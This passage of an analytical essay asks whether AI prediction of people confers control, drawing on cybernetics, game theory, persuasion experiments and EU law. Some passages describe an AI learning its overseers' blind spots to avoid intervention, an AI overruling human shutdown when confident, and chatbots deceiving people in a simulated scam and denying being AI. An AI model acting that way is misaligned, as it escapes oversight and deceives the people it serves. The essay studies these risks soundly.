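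None of these conditions can restore the balance unless the losing side notices that it is losing. Players in matching pennies see the score after every round, so a losing player has a reason to change tactics. Someone using a shopping app never sees how often it predicted her correctly or what those predictions cost her, so she has little reason to become less predictable. The fourth premise is therefore fairly plausible for everyday dealings with companies and their AI systems. It is less plausible when people design the interaction themselves, as with random checks, because they can decide in advance what to measure and when to leave a choice to chance.

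## Does better prediction give control?

The last premise of the argument is that the better predictor gains control. AI that predicts people better than they predict it would threaten their control only if this premise is true. Controlling something requires a goal, a way to observe what is happening, an action that makes a difference, and another observation to check whether a correction is needed. For example, a driver who wants to stay in her lane watches the road, turns the wheel and watches again.

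Prediction can help a controller choose an action, but some control works without it. A thermostat turns on the heating after a room has cooled, without forecasting anything. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) describes both correction and anticipation in a cow. When the cow's blood cools, part of its brain makes the body generate more heat. But if a cold wind blows, nerves in the skin detect it and the cow produces extra heat before its blood has cooled. Acting on the cause of a problem can in principle prevent it completely, while a correction always comes after some error. Prediction is therefore most valuable where waiting to correct an error would cause serious harm or make correction impossible.

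*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The definition excludes anything that would happen anyway, so people don't control the sunrise even though they can predict it very accurately.

### Having enough responses

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) uses a simple game to show what control requires besides prediction. One player picks a disturbance, numbered 1 to 3. The other, the regulator, sees the choice and picks a response. The table gives the outcome for each pair of choices, and the regulator wants outcome *a*.

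| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

The regulator can always win by answering disturbance 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. If she had to respond before seeing the disturbance, she would win exactly as often as she predicted it correctly, so better prediction would give her more control.

But it would do so only because every row contains an *a*. Another of Ashby's tables, with five disturbances and four responses, doesn't contain the outcome *c*, so a regulator who wants *c* will always lose, even if she knows exactly which disturbance is coming.

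Ashby's law of requisite variety generalises this. Suppose there are nine disturbances and three responses, and no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. The regulator needs a different response each time to keep the outcome the same, so she can do this for at most three disturbances. There will be at least 9/3, or three, different outcomes however well she plays. In general,

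number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses.

The law of requisite variety assumes that no single response works against two different disturbances, which is often false. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment just by varying how much it moves around at random. *The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) calls the law a limited tautology, and Ashby himself wrote that it "owes nothing to experiment". It is still a useful reminder that a predictor must be able to do something about what it predicts. Software that predicts a customer will cancel her subscription can't keep her unless it can also, for example, offer a discount or hide the cancel button.

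### Whether a good regulator must be a model

The title of Conant and Ashby's paper suggests that control always requires a model of the thing being controlled. Their proof shows much less. They measure a regulator's success by the entropy of the outcomes,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of each outcome. This is 0 if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as outcomes become more varied. Suppose a regulator has achieved the lowest possible entropy. In any one state of the system, all the actions it ever takes must lead to the same outcome, because otherwise it could lower the entropy by changing how often it takes each one. It can therefore drop all but one action for each state and do just as well. This leaves a rule that assigns one action to each state, and Conant and Ashby count such a rule as a model.

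The proof covers only the simplest of the best regulators, and Conant and Ashby accept that others may succeed without being models. Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the proof also assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly. The word "good" is misleading too, because it means only that the outcome is steady. A commenter on Wentworth's piece imagines a regulator that does nothing and leaves the streets full of rubbish. If the streets are dirty every day, the outcome's entropy is 0. Cleaners who got them clean on half of days would raise it to 1 bit, and so count as worse regulators. Choosing a different outcome to keep steady avoids this problem, but the theorem doesn't show which outcome is worth having.

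A more serious problem is that the definition of a model is too loose. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that it applies even to systems that don't use an internal model. For example, a rule that assigns the same action to every state would count as a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove instead that if an agent keeps things within acceptable limits, an observer can always interpret it as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them as it senses more. But those beliefs may be trivial, and another observer could interpret the same agent differently.

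A model may well be necessary for difficult kinds of control, but it isn't enough. A meteorologist who predicts a storm perfectly can't divert it, but her forecast helps an airline protect its passengers by cancelling flights.

Better prediction can give influence without giving control. A parent who sees a toddler eyeing the biscuits knows when to move them to a higher shelf, but this works because the parent is taller. The toddler may predict the parent better in some ways, and know how much screaming will get the biscuits back. This gives her some influence, but the parent still decides when she goes to bed. Similarly, a dog may know from the sound of a drawer that its owner is about to take it for a walk, but it still goes on the lead because it can't undo the clip.

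### Predicting the effect of an action

Steering people requires conditional predictions of what they would do in response to different actions, like the shop's forecast of what a customer will buy after seeing an advertisement. For example, a gym might be deciding which members to email a reminder. The figures below are invented.

| Members | Chance of a visit without an email | Chance with an email | Effect of the email |
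|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 95% | 96% | 1 point |
| Wavering | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| Lapsed | 5% | 6% | 1 point |

The effect of the email is

P(visit | email) − P(visit | no email).

The gym can predict with 95% accuracy what regular and lapsed members will do if it doesn't email them, but emailing them changes almost nothing. It can influence wavering members, even though its predictions about them are no better than chance. The most predictable people may therefore be the hardest to influence.

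A good record of past behaviour may not reveal these effects. If the gym has emailed only lapsed members, its records will show that people who get emails rarely visit, so the emails will look harmful. To find the real effect, the gym could email a random half of 2,000 wavering members and compare the two halves. The comparison would measure the 15-point effect with a standard error of about 2 points, even though nobody could tell which members the email had persuaded. A company can therefore change how a group behaves without predicting any individual in it particularly well.

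Ashby's table consists of conditional predictions, since each row shows what would follow from each possible response. Most of the evidence that AI can predict people comes from answers and choices that the predictor did nothing to change, so it is only weak evidence that AI could steer people. Developers can rerun a model to test directly how their actions change its behavior.

### Exploiting how someone learns

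A result in game theory supports the premise more directly. In 2012, William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson discovered strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that let one player force an unequal division of the rewards. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) describes how some of these, called extortion strategies, work against an opponent who blindly adjusts his play to increase his own score.

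Suppose Rita uses such a strategy against Paul. She needs to remember only the last round, and then cooperates with the probability shown.

| Last round | Rita's points | Paul's points | Chance that Rita cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 11/13 |
| Only Rita cooperated | 0 | 5 | 1/2 |
| Only Paul cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7/26 |
| Neither cooperated | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In a long game, Rita must stop cooperating about as often as she starts again. Let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be the shares of rounds in which both cooperate, only Rita does and only Paul does. Then

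(2/13)v₁ + (1/2)v₂ = (7/26)v₃.

With the points in the table, this is the same equation as

Rita's average − 1 = 3 × (Paul's average − 1).

If neither player ever cooperated, each would average 1 point. Whatever Paul does, Rita's gain over that average is three times his.

| How often Paul cooperates | Rita's average | Paul's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
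| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

Paul does best by always cooperating, as *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) notes about extortion strategies in general. If he keeps adjusting towards whatever earns him more, he will end up always cooperating, and Rita will score nearly twice as much as he does. If both had always cooperated, each would have averaged 3.

Rita only has to predict how Paul would learn to respond to her strategy, not his individual moves. If Paul works out what she is doing, he can refuse to cooperate until she offers better terms. He would lose 0.91 points a round by refusing, and she would lose 2.73, so he has a strong bargaining position. *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) therefore treats an opponent with theory of mind as very different from one who merely adapts.

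Paul's threat works only if Rita can change her strategy. If she has left the game to a program and can't intervene, he can't bargain with her, and cooperating is still his best option. Some of her power therefore comes from being committed to her strategy, which takes no skill at prediction.

Paul could also stop playing. *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020) points out that these strategies cannot control matches they don't play in. Similarly, a customer can escape this treatment by leaving the company, unless its competitors do the same or leaving is very costly.

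Extortion also does badly when it becomes common. Two players using Rita's strategy would soon stop cooperating and get 1 point each. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) shows that such strategies give way to less coercive ones as players evolve. But *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) finds that extortion does much better when the two players come from separate populations, where extorters need not play against each other. Companies and their customers, or AI systems and people, are closer to this case.

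The first experiment with people, by Christian Hilbe and colleagues, appeared to refute the theory, but *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports a later experiment in which extortion did better. The theory shows that understanding how someone learns can give power over them, but only in a relationship they can't easily leave or renegotiate.

### Levers that don't depend on prediction

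People can limit an AI system without predicting what it will do. Ashby contrasts a fencer, who must watch his opponent closely and parry each thrust, with a tortoise, whose shell protects it against many kinds of blow. A spending limit on a bank card works like the shell because it caps what a shopper can lose, whatever tactics a shop's software uses.

Developers have stronger powers of the same kind. They can train a system to behave differently, restrict the accounts and computers it can use, or shut it down. An agent without a company's bank password can't easily empty the company's account, however well it predicts the finance director. These powers are a good reason to doubt that the better predictor automatically gains control.

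Training, restrictions and shutdown can all fail as ways to control an AI system. Training corrects only the faults that developers notice, and a system may behave well in training but badly elsewhere. Restrictions weaken as people give a system more access to make it more useful. Shutdown comes too late if the harm is fast. If a trading program loses $1 million a minute, and its owners take 5 minutes to notice and 10 to agree to stop it, they lose $15 million. Shutdown also fails if the system has copied itself to other computers, or if a hospital depends on it so heavily that nobody dares switch it off.

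Chin and colleagues separate what a system of control can do from what it will actually do. A switch that nobody is willing to use adds only to what the system can do. Prediction could matter most for what the system will actually do, because an AI that predicted its overseers well enough might learn which faults they would overlook and how much loss they would tolerate. It could then keep its behaviour within those limits, without having to overpower anyone. Random checks would make this harder, but people would still need to recognise a fault when they saw it. Controls are therefore most reliable when they work automatically, as a spending limit does, and least reliable when someone must first decide that something is wrong.

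### Why an assistant has to predict people

An AI system that predicts people badly can also leave them with less control, because it will do things they didn't want. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for help with a tax return. She may want to find an adviser, fill in the form or learn how taxes work, and the assistant is more likely to give her what she wants if it can tell which. A wrong guess could be serious once the assistant can act for her, since it might respond to a complaint about her boss by sending a letter of resignation.

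Street also warns that the same skill could help a system deceive or manipulate its users, whether by accident or because a developer profits from it. Even a system that only tries to please may put a user's immediate wishes ahead of her longer-term goals. For example, it might avoid challenging her political biases when she is trying to choose the best candidate.

Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this problem with "assistance games", in which a system tries to give a person what she wants but is uncertain what that is. Its uncertainty can give it a reason to let her switch it off. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan would benefit her by 10 points and a 40% chance that it would harm her by 10. Going ahead is worth

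0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

points on average. If it lets her stop any plan that would harm her, and she always judges correctly, the average rises to 0.6 × 10, or 6.

This reason weakens as the system gets better at predicting her. If it is 99% sure that she would benefit, going ahead is worth 9.8 points and letting her decide is worth 9.9. But if she misjudges one plan in 20, letting her decide is worth only about 9.4, so a system that cared only about the expected benefit would overrule her. That might be right if its confidence were justified, but if it were overconfident, she could no longer correct its mistakes. Developers may therefore want a system to accept being switched off even when it is confident that it knows best.

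### Who holds the predictor

An AI system, the company that operates it and the state may have different goals, so it matters whose control would increase if AI predicted people better than they predict it. Chin and colleagues argue that control always depends on who has it and at what level. A delivery company doesn't steer its drivers' trucks, but it sets their routes and offers bonuses, which lets it control whether parcels arrive on time. If it could predict how each driver would respond to a bonus, it could control deliveries more precisely, but the drivers might have less say over their working day.

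The value of a prediction also depends on what its holder can do with it. If an AI system predicts who will attend a protest, a shop could use the list to advertise umbrellas, while the police could use it to close streets or make arrests. The predictions would be equally accurate in both cases. A state can also force a company to hand over its predictions, or forbid the company from making them.

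People can also lose control without anybody gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with AI-generated evidence. Such courts would find it harder to reach sound verdicts, even if no AI system or company was working toward that result.

If an AI system predicted its operator and the operator's customers better than they predicted it, the operator could gain control over the customers while losing control over the system. The operator would have a reason to intervene if the system harmed the operator's interests, but much less reason if the system was profitably steering customers. The customers couldn't shut the system off themselves, but they could stop using the service or ask a court or regulator to intervene.

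## Evidence on how prediction shifts influence over people

Researchers have measured how much AI can change what people believe, whom they trust and what they choose. Its influence is often substantial, but in most of these experiments it doesn't seem to depend on the AI knowing much about the person.

### Persuasion with and without personal details

An AI that can predict what will convince someone should be able to write them a more persuasive argument. Matz, Teeny and colleagues found early support for this in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024). In studies with 1,788 people in total, messages that ChatGPT wrote to suit people's psychological profiles influenced them more than messages that ignored those profiles.

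*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on how personal details affect persuasion in live debates. In the experiment, 900 people argued online for about ten minutes over questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

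The table shows how each kind of opponent changed the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the other side, compared with a human opponent who had no personal details about the participant.

| Opponent | Change in odds |
|---|---|
| Person with personal details | −15.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal details | +21.9% |
| GPT-4 with personal details | +81.2% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. Odds of 1.812 to 1 mean that when GPT-4 with personal details and a human opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64.4% of the time (1.812/2.812).

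This shows that GPT-4 with personal details beat people, but not that the details made the difference. Showing that would require GPT-4 to do better with the details than without them. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that it did (p = 0.04), but they had made a calculation error. Their *Author Correction*, published in September 2026, gives p = 0.07, which is not significant by the usual standard. Their best estimate is still that the details raised the odds by 48.7%, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 3% fall to a 128% rise.

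*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study, which could detect even a small effect. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models, most of which tried to change the person's mind on one of 707 political issues. Some models received the person's starting opinion and reasons for it, and some also used nine other facts, such as age and party. The table compares the effect of this information with the effects of other ways to make a model more persuasive, in points on a 100-point scale of agreement.

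| Change to the model | Extra persuasion |
|---|---|
| Giving it personal information | 0.43 points |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train it | 1.59 points |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence | 2.29 points |
| Choosing its replies with a program that predicts persuasion (open models) | 2.32 points |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 points |

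No method of personalisation added more than 1 point, while a conversation with the newer GPT-4o moved people by about 12 points. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, so the difference between them most likely came from how OpenAI trained them after the initial stage of learning to predict text.

Prediction helped in one of these cases. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a program to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This is a conditional prediction, like the gym's estimate of an email's effect. The method raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o, but added only 0.63 points on average to the leading commercial models. It also led the open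 models to make more factual claims, so it may have worked largely by learning what persuades most people. Across the study, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

Knowing the individual may still be useful, for two reasons. First, a chatbot learns about people from what they say, so even one without a profile can respond to their objections. This may be partly why a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. Second, age and party may be the wrong facts to use. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argue that personality and moral values should matter more, because people may not care much about their demographic group. The study by Hackenburg and colleagues is therefore strong evidence about persuasion that uses the kind of facts in a typical customer database, but weaker evidence about a system that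 has read someone's messages for years.

Later results are also mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) had people read posts from six cancer charities and divide 10 cents between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote some of the posts and people wrote the others, often for a particular group, such as young, left-leaning, non-religious women. GPT-4.5's posts raised slightly more money in both experiments. Posts written for the reader's own group raised more in one experiment, and posts written for a group the reader didn't belong to raised less in the other. On average, AI doesn't seem to persuade better than people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined studies that compared the two and found a difference of only 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

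### A simulated romance scam

In August 2026, news outlets reported that chatbots were better than people at a scam in which criminals befriend someone for weeks and then push a fake investment. *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) described an experiment in which 22 people spent a week texting two strangers, one of which was a chatbot pretending to be human. On the last day, 46% of participants agreed to install an app the chatbot recommended, and 18% agreed to install one the human recommended.

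The human partners in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) were people from a university who had six hours of training and did the texting as part of their normal work. Real scammers have far more practice, and many are trafficking victims whose bosses threaten them with violence if they miss their targets. The percentages also represent only 10 people against 4. The chatbot recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle app, which may have affected how many people agreed.

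Participants trusted the chatbot significantly more and sent it most of their messages. It may have helped that the chatbot kept a summary of each day's conversation and could refer back to what someone had told it. But participants mainly praised it for being kind and attentive, and it recovered easily even after forgetting someone's name. This suggests that a chatbot that listens patiently and always replies may not need to predict people very well to gain their trust. The experiment didn't include a chatbot without memory for comparison, so it can't show how much the chatbot's knowledge of each person mattered.

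Real scammers use personal knowledge to choose their victims. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations. One said that workers had to find out a target's job, family background, hobbies and investment experience in the first few conversations, and that the team then decided whether to continue. The team was predicting who had money and was likely to hand it over. Chatbots could make this prediction less important, because a scammer who pays almost nothing for each conversation can afford to pursue unlikely victims too.

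### Believing that an AI has predicted you

People may also change their behaviour because they think an AI can predict them, even if it can't. Aoi Naito and Hirokazu Shirado tested this in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, using a version of Newcomb's problem. Participants could take two boxes, A and B, or only box B, and an AI had supposedly predicted their choice. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that they would take only box B, and was otherwise empty. The contents were already fixed when they chose.

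| | AI predicted "only B" | AI predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $3 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $4 | $1 |

One argument is that people should take both boxes, because they get $1 more whatever the AI predicted. The opposing argument treats the choice as evidence of the prediction. If the AI is usually right, people who take only box B will usually find $3 in it, and people who take both will usually get just $1. Suppose the AI is right with probability *p*, whichever choice someone makes. On this second way of reasoning, taking only box B is better if

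3*p* > 1 + 3(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be more than two-thirds.

In the first experiment, 41% of people gave up the sure dollar when they thought an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had decided what was in the box. In a second experiment with 601 people, 42% to 45% gave it up with an AI and 15% with a random device. Some people gave up the dollar even without a prediction, perhaps partly from confusion, but believing that an AI had made one raised the share by 15 to 30 percentage points.

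The AI had not predicted anything. In the first experiment, the software always put $3 in box B, so everyone who left box A behind lost a dollar. In one version of the second experiment, a chatbot asked people about a recent expensive purchase and their attitudes to luck and regret. It was then instructed to describe their personality and say that it knew what they would do. These participants were no more likely to give up the dollar than people who only read that an AI had made a prediction.

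Participants also expected the AI to be right only about 62% of the time, on average. At that accuracy, taking only box B earns an average of $1.86 and taking both earns $2.14, so even the expected-value argument for taking only box B fails. People who gave up the dollar expected about the same accuracy as people who took it. The two groups seem to have differed in whether they felt that their choice was tied to the prediction, which is a reason to doubt that better information about AI's accuracy would remove the effect.

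Experience did not completely remove this effect either. In a later experiment, some people played five rounds against an AI that always predicted they would take both boxes. In the last round, 31% of them still took only box B and got nothing.

Predictions made by humans also have this effect. In three imaginary situations, 27% of people gave up a benefit because of an AI's prediction and 37% because of a human expert's, compared with 11% when there was no prediction. In one situation, a phone company had already used its prediction of each customer's data use to decide who would get a discount. Some people then turned down a coupon for free data, even though using it could no longer affect whether they got the discount.

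These experiments show that someone can gain influence from a reputation for prediction alone. A company could exploit this even without a reversal, by exaggerating how well its software predicts its customers. However, the real stakes were only a few dollars, so the results don't show how people would behave with a job or a house at risk. Some philosophers also think it is rational to take only box B if the predictor is good enough. If AI became very good at predicting people, its reputation might influence them more, and they would have a better reason to act on that reputation.

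### Handing decisions to an assistant

People can also lose influence over their own lives by leaving decisions to AI. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in the UK whether an imaginary city should set aside money for the risks of a flood barrier, as a group of experts recommended. Participants then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the funding then rejected it, depending on the version of the assistant. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it then approved it.

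Knowing about the participants didn't make the assistant more persuasive. In some versions, it explained its points with comparisons from the person's work, studies or hobbies. Used alone, these comparisons reduced the assistant's effect on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points out of 100. Adding praise and emojis cancelled out most of the loss, but the plain, impersonal assistant was still the most persuasive. One possible reason is that the comparisons made the answers longer without adding anything about the budget.

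People who rated themselves as more familiar with AI were more likely to follow the assistant, although they trusted its competence less. Participants in the box experiments who knew more about AI were also more likely to give up the dollar. Teaching people about AI may therefore not make them harder to influence. But the budget had no real consequences, and nobody heard the same arguments from a person, so some participants may have changed their minds because they heard the other side, whoever presented it.

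*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer experiment on personal advice, in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One chatbot started afresh each day, another remembered earlier conversations, and a third had a profile of the person from a long questionnaire. The two personalised chatbots did not make people feel closer to them than the one that started afresh did, or make people more likely to accept impossible suggestions in a final test. After the first conversation, people were less inclined to follow the personalised chatbots' advice.

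Using a chatbot at all may have mattered more. After five days, people who had used the ordinary chatbot or the one with a memory felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than they had before. Those whose chatbot had a questionnaire profile showed no such drop for friends and experts. Because every group used a chatbot, answering the same questions twice could have caused some of the change.

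Memory did lead people to open up faster, which could increase a predictive imbalance. The number of personal details they revealed rose by about 0.16 per session with the ordinary chatbot and about 0.25 with the one with memory. If this continued for months, an assistant with memory would have much more information for predicting its user, while the user would learn little more about the assistant.

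Leaving decisions to a good predictor can be perfectly sensible. Suppose an assistant orders a woman's groceries. A wrong order costs her £5, and checking an order costs her 50p worth of time. Checking is worthwhile only if

chance of a wrong order × £5 > £0.50,

which means that more than 10% of orders must be wrong. If the assistant gets one order in five wrong, she should check them all, and she will catch its mistakes. If it improves to one in twenty, she should stop checking. She then loses only 25p per order on average, instead of the 50p she was spending on checks, but she no longer notices when something goes wrong. If the shop later changes the assistant to favour its own brands, she may not find out.

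### Losing control without an opponent

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part. A government that relies on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and workers can go on strike if it treats them badly. If AI did most of the work, governments and companies would have less reason to care what people want. This could happen without any AI system seeking power or deceiving anyone. Each decision to replace people with AI could look reasonable, because AI would be cheaper or better at that particular job, and anyone who refused to use it would fall behind. These changes could also reinforce each other, for example if companies that no longer needed workers used their wealth to change the law.

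This argument doesn't depend on a reversal, since AI can replace a worker without being able to predict her. But prediction could speed up the process. A government that could foresee protests would depend less on its citizens' consent, and people whose assistants anticipated what they wanted might get less practice at making decisions.

One objection is that people can keep power without working. Pensioners live on savings and taxes, yet politicians still compete for their votes. But pensioners may be safe because their societies still depend on people in general, and elections might protect them less if that changed. People could also use AI advisers to spot the loss of control early and organise against it. This would help only if the advisers served their users, and users who had stopped checking might not know whether they did. The argument is also a forecast, and there is little direct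 evidence of how quickly institutions would stop responding to people they no longer needed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also considers a more direct loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. It includes theory of mind and persuasion among the relevant capabilities. A system with both could work out what its overseers would notice and then talk them out of intervening. The persuasion experiments are only indirect evidence about this danger, because most measured how members of the public reacted to a short conversation, not how trained staff would react to a system they were monitoring.

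### Legal limits

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies when a technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

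These conditions exclude much of the influence that researchers have measured. A chatbot that changes a voter's mind with accurate facts doesn't break the ban, however well it chose those facts. Falsely claiming to have predicted someone's choice is deceptive, but losing a dollar is not significant harm. A romance scam could meet every condition, but fraud was already illegal, and the hard part is detecting it. Gressel and colleagues tested three commercial filters on 250 simulated scam conversations, and none correctly identified any, because the messages looked like ordinary friendly chat.

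Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, point out that small harms to individuals might add up to a large harm to society, which a rule about significant harm could miss. In their experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried to steer decisions about public policy, money or health. The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but using manipulative techniques more often did not consistently make it more successful, which makes manipulation hard to judge from a model's words alone. Results also differed between countries and topics, so a regulator could not safely assume that a model that passed a test on health advice in Britain would be harmless when it gave financial advice in India.

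The AI Act also requires chatbots to let people know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. Developers could do more to make their models follow this rule. Gressel and colleagues told models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to pose as a person, then repeatedly asked them whether they were AI. None of the models ever disclosed that it was.

Other European rules limit prediction more directly. People can order a company to stop profiling them for direct marketing, and the largest online platforms must offer at least one way of recommending content that doesn't use a profile of the user. These rules help only people who know about them and use them.
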